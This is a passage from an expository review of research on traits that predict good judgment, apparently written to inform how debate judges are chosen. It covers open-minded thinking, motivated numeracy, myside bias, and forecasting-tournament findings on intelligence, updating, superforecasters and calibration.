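Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) no longer predicted performance on either task. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected the earlier correlation with the ranges if it still existed, but it had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the smaller correlation with choices. Haran and colleagues conclude that high scorers had done better because they gathered more information, and that they didn't use the information they had any better.

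The conclusion fits the choices better than the ranges. Going from two looks to five improved people's choices but not their ranges, so looking more probably doesn't explain the better ranges in the first study. Some other difference between people who chose to look often and people who didn't may explain them.

In the third study, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unidentified past season. Before each prediction they could ask for up to ten facts, one at a time, such as a team's record or its injuries. On average, they asked for about two, got 5.65 games right and were 71% confident. High AOT scorers again asked for more facts. In the six games that the team with the better record won, they made more correct predictions (a correlation of about .21) and were less overconfident (about −.20). In the four upsets they did slightly worse than other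 people, though the difference could be due to chance.

AOT did not predict confidence in either set of games. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so the lower overconfidence in the six games came from predicting more of them correctly. The split between the two sets also favours AOT, because nobody can tell which games will be upsets until they are over. Haran and colleagues reply that facts about the teams point to the right winner more often than not, so gathering them helps over time.

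That reply is weaker in a debate, where one debater may be choosing facts to mislead. A judge who reads a fixed transcript is also in much the same position as the participants in the second study, where AOT made no difference. AOT might matter more if judges can ask questions, check sources or decide when they have read enough.

### Rating arguments about one's own opinions

Participants in the picture and football studies had no opinion to defend, so those studies couldn't test whether open-minded people are fairer to evidence against their own views. Stanovich and West had tested something close to this in a 1997 paper, *Reasoning Independently of Prior Belief and Individual Differences in Actively Open-Minded Thinking*. Their task is more like judging a debate than any other laboratory task used with AOT.

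Participants in the Argument Evaluation Test first rate how far they agree with a series of opinions on public questions. Later they read short exchanges about the same opinions, in which a fictional person named Dale states a view and gives a reason, a critic objects, and Dale replies. For example, Dale might say that cars should be banned from city centres because shops do better without traffic. The critic objects that shops would struggle to get deliveries, and Dale answers that lorries could come at night. Participants take the factual claims as true and rate the strength of Dale's reply, regardless of what they think of the conclusion.

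Experts rate the same replies. For each participant, Stanovich and West then fitted an equation of this form:

participant's rating = constant + a × experts' rating + b × participant's own agreement with Dale

The weight a measures how strongly a person responds to the quality of an argument, and b measures how much extra credit they give to conclusions they like. Suppose Ines has a = 0.5 and b = 0, while Karl has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. Both respond equally to argument quality, but Karl also gives extra credit to arguments that support his side.

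Stanovich and West used the first weight as their main score. They found that students with more cognitive ability scored higher, as did students with higher AOT, and that AOT still predicted the score after controlling for ability. This is better evidence for choosing judges by AOT than the search experiments are, because all the students read the same exchanges and none could score higher by searching for more information.

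A high score does not prove that someone is free of bias, because Ines and Karl would get the same score on the first weight. Participants also judge how strong a reply is and never give a probability, so the test does not measure calibration. Its standard is expert opinion about the argument, but a debate judge has to work out which side is right, and experts could rate an argument highly even when its claim is false.

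### Numeracy and politically welcome answers

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory that people who are good with numbers use that skill to reach the answer their group prefers, because they have more to lose from disagreeing with their group than from being wrong about gun policy. Choosing able judges would reduce bias if it came from weak reasoning, but may not if this theory is right.

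In 2013, a sample of 1,111 American adults each saw one of four versions of a small table. In two versions it gave results for a new skin cream, and in the other two it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. These are the numbers in one of the handgun versions, which *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* works through, with the percentages added:

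| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one, so the table favours the ban. But 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107, and anyone who compares only those numbers will conclude that bans increase crime. The other handgun version swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. The skin-cream versions worked the same way.

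Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped a good deal with the skin cream table. Among people at or above the 90th percentile on the numeracy test, 75% read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about handguns. With the handgun table, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics.

Kahan and colleagues estimated the bias for people who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right and for people who got three right. The more numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer was politically welcome than when it was unwelcome. For the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The theory depends on the difference between the two gaps, estimated at 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from 4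 to 36 points.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find this difference. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list six studies that did not reproduce it, three with mixed results, and one successful independent replication, in Australia. Kahan objected to how people were interpreting such failures. He argued that the replications had too few participants or differed too much from the original in design and sample, in correspondence published by Gelman (2018). A guest writer on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project site (2017) also disputed whether one of the failures was a convincing replication.

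Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to meet these objections. They used the same numbers in the table and recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original sample, from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was suitable. Each participant read about one of five disputed topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped by about the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (coefficients of .111 and .110). On gun control alone, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, though the difference between the halves could also be chance.

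The political bias is probably real, and numeracy probably does not make it worse in general, though it may help less on political questions. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave 974 British residents a similar table about either a skin cream or whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Highly numerate people got 88.5% right on the skin cream and 68.3% on the prayer rooms, while less numerate people did about equally badly on both (41% and 47%). The researchers found no sign that highly numerate people were more biased towards their own politics.

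However, their data are noisy. People with strongly authoritarian views also did much better on one version of the skin-cream problem than on the other (68% versus 36%), a difference with no obvious political explanation.

### Intelligence and bias towards one's own side

In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) review research on myside bias across many kinds of task and conclude that it has very little relation to intelligence. In one of their experiments, Americans were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to accept a German ban on an equally dangerous American car. More intelligent people showed the bias about as much as others did.

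This seems to conflict with the Argument Evaluation Test, where able students did better. One explanation is that people can score well on the test by following good arguments while still favouring their own side, as Karl does. Another is that the test's instructions tell people to set their opinions aside. Able people may be better at doing this when asked, without being any more likely to do it unasked. *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2007) gave no such instruction and reported that the bias was unrelated to ability. If this is the reason, a clear instruction to judges might help more than a higher cut-off on an intelligence test, and would cost almost nothing.

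Need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, doesn't seem to help either. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, people judged two invented studies on climate change. Those with a high need for cognition leaned towards their own attitudes as much as anyone else. More numerate people were better at telling the two studies' results apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether they leaned less towards their own attitudes.

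Paying people to be accurate, another obvious remedy, has worked poorly. In the four studies of *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), people judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Their political views, or in the last study their environmentalism, affected their answers when the content touched on those views, and bonuses for correct answers did not remove the effect.

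Changing how people see the evidence looks more promising. Gustafsson and colleagues showed participants the same problem twice. When they added a paragraph explaining the calculation the second time, political bias shrank only slightly. In a second experiment, they printed the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, were among those who failed to reproduce Kahan and colleagues' result. But when they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely than the less numerate to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

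In a debate, each debater similarly has a reason to point out the reading the other has left out. Numeracy may therefore help a debate judge more than it helps someone reading a table alone, although Ballarini and Sloman's participants considered rival readings of one small table and did not judge a debate.

Most of these experiments use topics that divide people politically, but Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions do. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. A judge deciding which version of a software library is running probably favors no answer at the start. The judge may come to favor one after a persuasive opening statement, but none of these studies tested how people treat opinions they have just formed.

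### Problems with the questionnaire

The questionnaire asks how people ought to think, so the desirable answers are easy to spot. For example, one of the seven items Haran and colleagues used is that people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs. Few applicants for a job as a judge would disagree with that, regardless of how they actually think.

Scores on questions like these varied enough to tell participants apart in Haran and colleagues' first study, although one might expect nearly everyone to score close to the maximum. The regression results imply an average of about 4.9 on the scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. But the participants answered anonymously for 50 cents and had no reason to try to look good. Scores would probably cluster closer to the maximum if they were used to decide who got the work.

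Carelessness can also distort the scores. Someone who ticks boxes at random will average about 4, which is below the mean in that study, and will probably also rush through the pictures after a single look. A few such people would produce a correlation between AOT and search even if open-mindedness had no effect on search. The second study is evidence against this as the main explanation, because careless people should have done badly there too, but AOT did not predict performance.

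The questionnaire's reliability also varies widely between samples. The values mentioned earlier were about .6 to .9, but reliability was only .24 in one group of paid online workers, low enough to make any observed correlation with accuracy about half its true size. AOT did predict accuracy in the large forecasting tournament, but only modestly.

Recent work on the scale has focused on its wording, especially the word "belief", which religious people may read differently from others. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) used eight items about whether people should revise their views in light of evidence. The items referred to "beliefs" in the first study and "opinions" in the next two. Stanovich and Toplak later recommended a new thirteen-item scale.

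PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* reports a study of 682 American adults that used a thirteen-item scale without the word "belief". The new wording should make scores fairer to religious people. But the study compared answers from a single online survey, so it cannot support the headline's claim that open-mindedness protects people from extremism. The new items are still self-report, and an applicant could guess which answers score well as easily as with the old ones.

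It is not clear that a judge should have the highest possible AOT score. Stanovich's group treats AOT as a supplement to its tests of rational thinking because more of a disposition is not always better. *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, a 2025 chapter on AOT, argues similarly that scepticism can protect people from propaganda but can also lead them to doubt well-founded scientific conclusions. A judge who considers every objection afresh may be misled by a debater who keeps raising new ones.

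## Traits measured before a forecasting tournament

People in a forecasting tournament give probabilities over months or years, before anyone knows the answers, whereas laboratory sessions last an hour or two and usually use questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Mellers and colleagues used a tournament to compare most of the traits discussed so far. Their 743 volunteers took tests of ability, thinking style and political knowledge, then spent two years estimating the probabilities of world events.

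### The tournament and its forecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started the tournament in 2011. Five university research groups, each with its own volunteers, competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. Mellers and colleagues belonged to the most successful group, the Good Judgment Project.

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. The volunteers were 83% men, with an average age of 36, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training beyond the required bachelor's degree.

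The tests took about two hours. To measure ability, the volunteers attempted twelve of Raven's matrices, the three original problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), four newer problems of the same kind, and three numeracy questions. One of the newer CRT problems asks whether roses must be flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals, and the correct answer is no. To measure thinking style, they filled in the seven-item questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) that Haran and colleagues used in the laboratory, and another on need for closure. They also said whether they were more like foxes or hedgehogs. Before each season they took a true-or-false test of political knowledge, with statements such as "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute".

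IARPA chose the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012 and whether the credit-rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. A question stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities until it closed. They answered whichever questions they liked, 121 on average. Those who answered enough questions earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, but a leader board showed the best Brier scores.

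The researchers also randomly assigned people to different working conditions. Some forecasters were trained in probabilistic reasoning and learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch out for wishful thinking. Some worked in online teams of about fifteen, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning, while others worked alone. Because assignment was random, the researchers could be fairly confident that these conditions caused the differences in accuracy that followed. They could be less confident about the traits, because people with high and low test scores may differ in many other ways.

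After the first year, the researchers moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and left them out of the main analysis, though including them did not change the results.

Forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.30. Someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. But a forecaster could get a good average by choosing easy questions, so Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores, comparing each person with everyone else who answered the same question. If scores on a question average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a forecaster who scores 0.10 has a standardised score of −1.

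This removes the advantage of picking easy questions but not of picking familiar subjects. Someone who follows Greek politics closely could answer the questions on Greece and skip those on Taiwan. A debate judge usually won't have that choice.

### What predicted accuracy

The table gives each measure's correlation with the standardised Brier score. Negative numbers mean that people with more of the trait were more accurate.

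| When measured or assigned | Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before forecasting | Raven's matrices | −.23 |
| | CRT, three original problems | −.15 |
| | CRT, four newer problems | −.14 |
| | Numeracy | −.09 |
| | AOT | −.10 |
| | Need for closure | .03 |
| | Being more of a hedgehog | .09 |
| | Political knowledge, first and second tests | −.18, −.20 |
| At random | Training in probabilistic reasoning | −.17 |
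| | Working in a team | −.30 |
| During forecasting | Forecasts per question (updating) | −.49 |
| | Time spent before forecasting | −.30 |
| | Number of questions attempted | .07 |

Raven's matrices predicted accuracy better than any other test, but with a correlation of −.23, someone in the top half on Raven's has only about a 57% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. The thinking-style questionnaires were weaker predictors. Mellers and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation for actively open-minded thinking (−.10) but not for numeracy (−.09), although the two correlations are nearly equal.

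Training, which was randomly assigned and took about an hour, had a slightly stronger relation with accuracy than either set of CRT problems, but a slightly weaker one than the knowledge tests. Working in a team, also randomly assigned, had a stronger relation than any test. An organisation that wants accurate forecasts might therefore gain at least as much from training and organising people as from selecting them.

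Mellers and colleagues then calculated multiple correlations, which measure how strongly an outcome correlates with the best weighted combination of several predictors. The multiple correlation with accuracy was .31 for the traits (intelligence, political knowledge and AOT), .34 for the two working conditions, and .54 for updating and time spent. For all seven predictors together, it was .64, which corresponds to 41% of the variance in accuracy.

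An organiser choosing among new applicants has only the tests, whose correlation of .31 with accuracy corresponds to about 10% of the variance. Intelligence alone had a correlation of −.22 with accuracy, or about 5% of the variance, so roughly half of the tests' predictive power came from other measures, mostly political knowledge. Those measures would probably be less useful for choosing debate judges, who get much of their information from the debaters.

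Even .31 is a little high, because the researchers used the same people to choose the best weights and to measure the fit. They acknowledge that the multiple correlations would be smaller for new forecasters. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* later examined individual differences and past performance in another tournament.

### Updating and time spent

The strongest predictor was updating, measured as the average number of forecasts a person made per question. The average was 1.58, which means that many people made only one forecast on a question.

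Part of the advantage of updating has little to do with good judgment. Suppose Amir and Lena both give a 70% chance that a president will still be in office in ninety days. After forty-five days the president is still there, so Lena moves to 90%, while Amir has stopped paying attention and stays at 70%. If the president lasts the full ninety days, a forecast of 70% scores 0.18 and one of 90% scores 0.02, so Lena averages 0.10 and Amir 0.18, even though they were equally good forecasters on the first day.

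When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, as expected if frequent updaters gain by keeping up with events, but the other predictors still mattered. A debate judge who gives one probability after reading a transcript is closer to someone making a first forecast than to someone who keeps updating.

The researchers also asked whether intelligent people were more accurate because they updated more. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and can include a variable that no single test measures. Here that variable is intelligence, defined as what the four ability tests have in common. One regression predicts updating from intelligence, political knowledge and teamwork. Another predicts the Brier score from those three plus updating, time spent, training and AOT.

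In the model's units, one more unit of intelligence goes with 0.34 more updating, and one more unit of updating goes with a Brier score 0.35 lower. The part of intelligence's effect that runs through updating is the product of these two numbers, and the model estimates the rest directly:

- through updating: 0.34 × (−0.35) = −0.12
- by other routes: −0.24
- total: −0.36

So about a third of the effect of intelligence works through updating, and the same calculation gives about 40% for political knowledge. These shares depend on the model having the direction of causation right, because nobody randomly assigned people to update often. Mellers and colleagues point out that able and knowledgeable people may enjoy forecasting more and so keep at it, or that people who get absorbed in the tournament may learn more about politics as a result.

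Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) had almost no correlation with how often forecasters updated (.05), although Haran and colleagues had found in the laboratory that people with high AOT scores looked at more evidence before answering. One explanation is that the number of forecasts is a poor measure of how much someone reads, since a person can spend an evening reading about the Syrian civil war and leave the forecast unchanged.

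In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at updating among 515 people who forecast alone during four years of the same tournament. Forecasters with higher AOT did tend to update more often, as did those with more political knowledge. Frequent updaters also clicked on more news links, which supports the idea that they gathered more information.

The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half and used behaviour on one half to predict accuracy on the other. How often people updated their forecasts was extremely stable, with a correlation of .98 between the halves. It was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but predicted the accuracy of their last forecasts better than anything else in the analysis.

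People who changed their probabilities in small steps were more accurate from the start. They also tended to have higher fluid intelligence, whereas the frequency of updating was unrelated to intelligence after controlling for update size. This makes the one-third estimate less certain, because Mellers and colleagues' model includes how often people updated but not by how much.

Telling people to change their minds less would be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the scores got worse by up to 4%. The best forecasters probably made small changes because their first forecasts needed little correction.

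Time spent before forecasting is harder to interpret. Mellers and colleagues measured it only in the second year, and people in teams spent longer (a correlation of .28). With the other predictors held constant, the relation between time spent and accuracy fell from −.30 to −.13. Spending longer on a question may help, or people may just spend longer when they have teammates' comments to read.

### Intelligence on early and late questions

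Psychologists disagree about how much intelligence matters once people have practised a skill. Some think top performers need exceptional ability, while others, notably Anders Ericsson, think ability matters little beyond a moderately high level and further improvement comes from practice. If practice evens out differences in ability, intelligence should predict accuracy best at the start of a tournament.

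Mellers and colleagues found that the correlation between Raven's scores and Brier scores weakened from −.22 on the first fifty questions to −.10 on the last fifty. Raven's scores therefore explained about 5% of the variance in accuracy at first and about 1% later. They got similar results when they compared the first and last thirty or forty questions.

The correlation could also have dropped for reasons other than practice. The later questions may have suited different skills, or some able forecasters may have lost interest by the second year. Noisier scores on the later questions would also weaken the correlation, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the later scores would have to be about one-fifth as reliable as the earlier ones.

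If practice narrowed the gap between more and less able forecasters, an intelligence test should be most useful for choosing judges who will decide only a few debates. But the researchers gave the forecasters feedback by updating their scores whenever a question closed. Judges get no such feedback when they decide debates on questions with no known answer, so practice may not narrow the gap between them in the same way.

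### Correcting for unreliable tests

The tests also differed in how reliably they measured anything, which makes the raw correlations an unfair comparison. Turning Spearman's formula around gives an estimate of what each correlation would be if neither the test nor the accuracy scores contained any luck:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of accuracy)

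For Raven's this is .23 / √(.71 × .88) = .29. The next table leaves out the minus signs.

| Test | Observed | Reliability of the test | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | .23 | .71 | .29 |
| Political knowledge, second test | .20 | .64 | .27 |
| CRT, three original problems | .15 | .55 | .22 |
| AOT | .10 | .65 | .13 |
| Numeracy | .09 | .11 | .29 |

In theory, correcting for unreliable measurement moves numeracy from last place to a tie for first. The correction barely changes the result for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) because its questionnaire was already reasonably reliable, so unreliability can't explain why AOT predicted accuracy so weakly.

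The corrected figure for numeracy is very imprecise because the formula multiplies both the observed correlation and its sampling error by 3.2. With 743 people, an observed correlation of .09 is compatible with true values from about .02 to .16, so the corrected figure could be anything from about .06 to .52. For Raven's, where the multiplier is only 1.3, the same calculation gives a range of .20 to .38.

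The reliability of .11 is also uncertain. The sample is too small to rule out a true value of .05, which would make the corrected correlation .43, or .20, which would make it .21. Because the three questions test different skills, Cronbach's alpha can also understate how similarly people would score if they took the test again. If this test-retest reliability were .50, the corrected correlation would be only .14.

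The test was also too easy. With pass rates of 93%, 92% and 86% on the three questions, at least 71% of the forecasters must have got them all right. These people all got the same score, though some may be statisticians and others may just be able to work out a percentage, and no formula can recover the difference. Those who made a mistake may have been bad with numbers, or they may have been tired after two hours of tests.

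The numeracy result is therefore consistent with numeracy mattering as much as intelligence or hardly at all. It does not contradict Winman and colleagues' result, which rested partly on a harder test. A better test, such as the Berlin Numeracy Test, would be more informative than any correction.

### A sample already high in ability

The forecasters were unusually able. They solved 8.56 of the twelve matrices on average, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the original CRT they averaged 2.10 out of 3, close to the 2.18 that Frederick found at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their average AOT score was 5.91 on the 1-to-7 scale, and nobody scored below 4.

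A trait can predict little in a sample whose members are much alike on it. If each extra matrix problem a person can solve improves their forecasts by the same small amount, ability will produce large differences in accuracy among people who solve anywhere from two to twelve. Among people who all solve nine or ten, those differences will be small, and differences in knowledge, effort and luck will outweigh them. The correlation between ability and accuracy is therefore lower in the second group, even though ability helps each person just as much.

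Psychologists call this restriction of range, and there is a standard correction for it. If u is the standard deviation of the trait in the wider population divided by its standard deviation in the sample, then

correlation in the wider population = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

For AOT, the wider population could be the Americans in Haran and colleagues' first study, who answered the same seven items and had a standard deviation of about 0.9. The forecasters' standard deviation was 0.6, so u is 1.5 and the correlation rises from .10 to .15. This correction is probably too large, because some people in the laboratory study may have clicked at random, which would have widened the spread of scores without reflecting real differences in open-mindedness.

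Range restriction probably affected Raven's scores less. Despite the high average, they ran from 0 to 12 with a standard deviation of 2.43. If u, the ratio of the wider population's standard deviation to the sample's, were 1.5, the population's standard deviation would be about 3.6, which seems too large for a test with only twelve puzzles. Correcting with a u of 1.2 raises the correlation from .23 to .27.

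It would be wrong to correct a figure for a narrow range of scores when it has already been corrected for unreliability, unless the reliability is adjusted too. A narrow range also lowers Cronbach's alpha, so the two corrections partly make up for the same loss.

The formula also applies to only one trait at a time, and the forecasters were unusual in other ways. The tournament began with 1,593 people, and Mellers and colleagues analysed those who took part in both years and made at least thirty forecasts. They were willing to spend two years reading about foreign governments for a few hundred dollars. Conscientiousness or interest in politics might predict accuracy well in the general public but hardly at all among people who have already shown so much of both.

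The corrected correlation is the better guide for an organiser who recruits judges from the general public. The uncorrected correlation is closer to what a test would achieve among graduates who have volunteered for difficult work, because the organiser has already done some of the selecting.

### Accuracy and calibration

All of these correlations are with accuracy, and accuracy depends on more than calibration. Statisticians can split an average Brier score into three parts:

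Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same ones. Calibration error corresponds to the calibration score in the Swedish quiz. Resolution, which Atanasov and colleagues call discrimination, means the same as before. One person can therefore beat another on the Brier score through better calibration, better resolution or both.

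Atanasov and colleagues sorted forecasters into four groups by how often and how much they updated their forecasts. They used half of the questions to form the groups and the other half to score the forecasters.

| Updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
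| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The best and worst groups differ by 0.140 in their Brier scores. The best group's better calibration accounts for 0.021 of this, or 15%. The other 85% comes from resolution, because the best group knew better which events were likely to happen. The two middle groups rank in a different order on calibration than on accuracy.

If the same is true of groups with high and low Raven's scores, intelligence may have little to do with calibration in this tournament. But resolution is also valuable in a judge. The more accurate forecasters' higher resolution could reflect skill at weighing evidence as well as knowledge of politics, though only the skill would carry over to judging debates.

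In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied the calibration of 2,860 of the project's forecasters over three years. The researchers defined a forecaster's confidence as the probability he or she gave to the outcome he or she thought most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 2 percentage points. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time.

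Overconfidence varied much more between people than its small average suggests. Among those who worked alone without training, its standard deviation was 9.4 points. But forecasters in the study answered only 65 questions on average, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points even if everyone were equally well calibrated. A trait could at best predict the rest of the variation.

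A good predictor of accuracy may not be a good predictor of calibration, as the working conditions show. In Mellers and colleagues' data, working in a team was more strongly related to accuracy than training was, but training was more strongly related to overconfidence. Among untrained people, overconfidence was 4.3 points for those working alone and 2.8 for those in teams, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people working alone, training reduced it from 4.3 to 2.0. Moore and colleagues explain that teams mainly helped people be right more often, while training mainly made them less confident.

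The same could be true of traits. Intelligence might help people find the right answer without helping them judge how sure to be, and numeracy might do the opposite, as the Swedish results suggest. The tournament produced the data to check this, because the volunteers took the tests and then made hundreds of thousands of forecasts. But Moore and colleagues left the analysis of the tests to Mellers and colleagues, who compared test results with Brier scores, not calibration.

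## Superforecasters compared with other forecasters

Tests taken before the tournament predicted accuracy only modestly. The Good Judgment Project also identified good forecasters more directly, by their results, and each year named the top 2% superforecasters. Comparing them with other forecasters shows what unusually good judgment looks like, but it is less useful for explaining where that judgment came from, because the researchers also changed the conditions in which superforecasters worked.

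### Selection and treatment

Superforecasters qualified only by their rank at the end of a season and did not have to pass a test of intelligence or open-mindedness. A season lasted about nine months and had more than a hundred questions, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). The researchers ranked people by Brier score if they stated probabilities and by earnings if they traded in the project's prediction markets.

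The following season, superforecasters could work together in elite teams. They had able teammates, a title to live up to and another year of practice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. The researchers did not randomly assign half of the top 2% to stay in ordinary conditions, so any later advantage could come from the forecasters themselves, their new conditions or both.

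One clue is how far superforecasters' scores fell the next year. The best performers in a contest have usually been lucky as well as good, so as a group they tend to do less well the next time (regression toward the mean). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The reliability of accuracy over two years was .88, which implies about .79 for a single year with half as many questions. Without special treatment, the group's average should therefore have dropped to about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, losing about a fifth of its lead.

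Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions and did not regress toward the mean in either of two consecutive years. Luck therefore can't have been the main reason they qualified. But even very skilled people would normally show some drop, so its absence suggests that the elite teams or the extra practice helped. Mellers and colleagues themselves conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and they credit abilities and thinking styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a richer working environment.

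Comparing forecasters just above and just below the top-2% cut-off is one way to separate these explanations. The two groups had almost the same record, but only those above the cut-off joined elite teams. If they were more accurate the next year than the group just below, the treatment would be the likely reason.

Debate judges picked for their track record may do less well than superforecasters did, because superforecasters worked in elite teams and the judges might not.

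### Traits and habits

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes better forecasters as more intelligent, better informed about politics, more actively open-minded and fonder of hard thinking. They were also competitive. Superforecasters had many of these traits and were more likely to be agnostic or atheist. The chapter suggests that this outlook led them to treat their beliefs as claims to test and made them less likely to see fate in coincidences.

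Most of these differences are probably modest, because the traits correlate only weakly with accuracy across all forecasters. Given the correlation of .23 between Raven's matrices and accuracy, the most accurate 2% of forecasters should score about 0.56 standard deviations above average on Raven's. They would solve 9.9 of the twelve puzzles, compared with an average of 8.6. By the same calculation, they would score about 6.1 on the 7-point scale for actively open-minded thinking (AOT), compared with 5.9 for all forecasters. These correlations give no reason to think that superforecasters have a rare type of mind, although the differences may be larger if the relation is stronger among the most accurate forecasters.

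Predicting from a trait whether someone is a superforecaster is even harder. On the same assumptions, only about 4% of forecasters with a perfect Raven's score would be superforecasters, the top 2%. That is twice the rate among all forecasters.

The ability tests have one advantage over the other comparisons, which is that people took them before making any forecasts, so membership of an elite team can't have raised their scores. Membership could easily have changed how often people updated their forecasts, how much they read, or whether they saw forecasting as a skill that comes with practice, as the most successful forecasters did.

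Superforecasters also used probabilities more precisely. Many people say 70% or 75% but rarely 72%, and the extra precision may not make a forecast more accurate. In a 2017 study that the chapter describes, Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding more than 750,000 forecasts from over 1,700 people and checking whether accuracy fell. They rounded each forecast to the middle of one of seven categories, because American intelligence analysts use a seven-step scale from "remote" to "almost certainly". They tried both equal-width categories and the unequal ones on the analysts' scale. The Brier scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale.

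| Group | Average Brier score | Increase with seven equal categories | Increase with the analysts' categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.38 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.27 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 10.4% | 6.1% |

Rounding hardly affected ordinary forecasters, but it removed information from superforecasters' answers. With seven equal categories, for example, a forecast of 1% becomes 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.0002 to about 0.01, and these losses accumulate for someone who is often right to say 1%. But according to the chapter, the harm from coarse scales did not depend on such extreme forecasts.

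People who made finer distinctions tended to be more accurate, to have had training in probabilistic reasoning, and to have spent longer in the tournament. Education, numeracy, cognitive ability and thinking style did not predict precision. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people can learn to be precise, but some of the pattern could also arise if good forecasters stayed in the tournament longer.

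In a debate, a form with seven boxes would probably be good enough for most judges but would fail to record some of what the best ones know.

Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a 2017 study by Mellers and colleagues as evidence that accurate forecasters also tend to excel at other quantitative and logical tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use them to judge debates, which is a different task from forecasting. However, someone can be good at logic problems and still be overconfident in their answers.

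### Calibration

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014), which first reported the tournament's experiments, found that training, working in teams and placement in elite teams all improved both calibration and resolution.

Tournament forecasters who had training and worked in teams were overconfident by only 0.7 percentage points on average, which left superforecasters little room to improve on them. These teams are a fairer comparison for superforecasters than untrained people working alone. An earlier review of laboratory studies had estimated overconfidence at 9 percentage points. When Moore and colleagues plotted how often forecasts came true against the confidence people had expressed, the results lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

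Individuals within the trained teams varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Luck alone would again produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Subtracting that variance leaves real differences with a standard deviation of around 4 points. Most people in these teams were therefore fairly well calibrated overall, whether or not they were among the most accurate.

The main exception was near-certain forecasts, which did worst when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare making these early forecasts to swinging for a home run in baseball and risking a strikeout.

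Practice does not seem to explain good calibration. Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, but people with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one. An extra season of forecasting therefore probably did little for superforecasters' calibration, although it may have improved their accuracy. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated on it.

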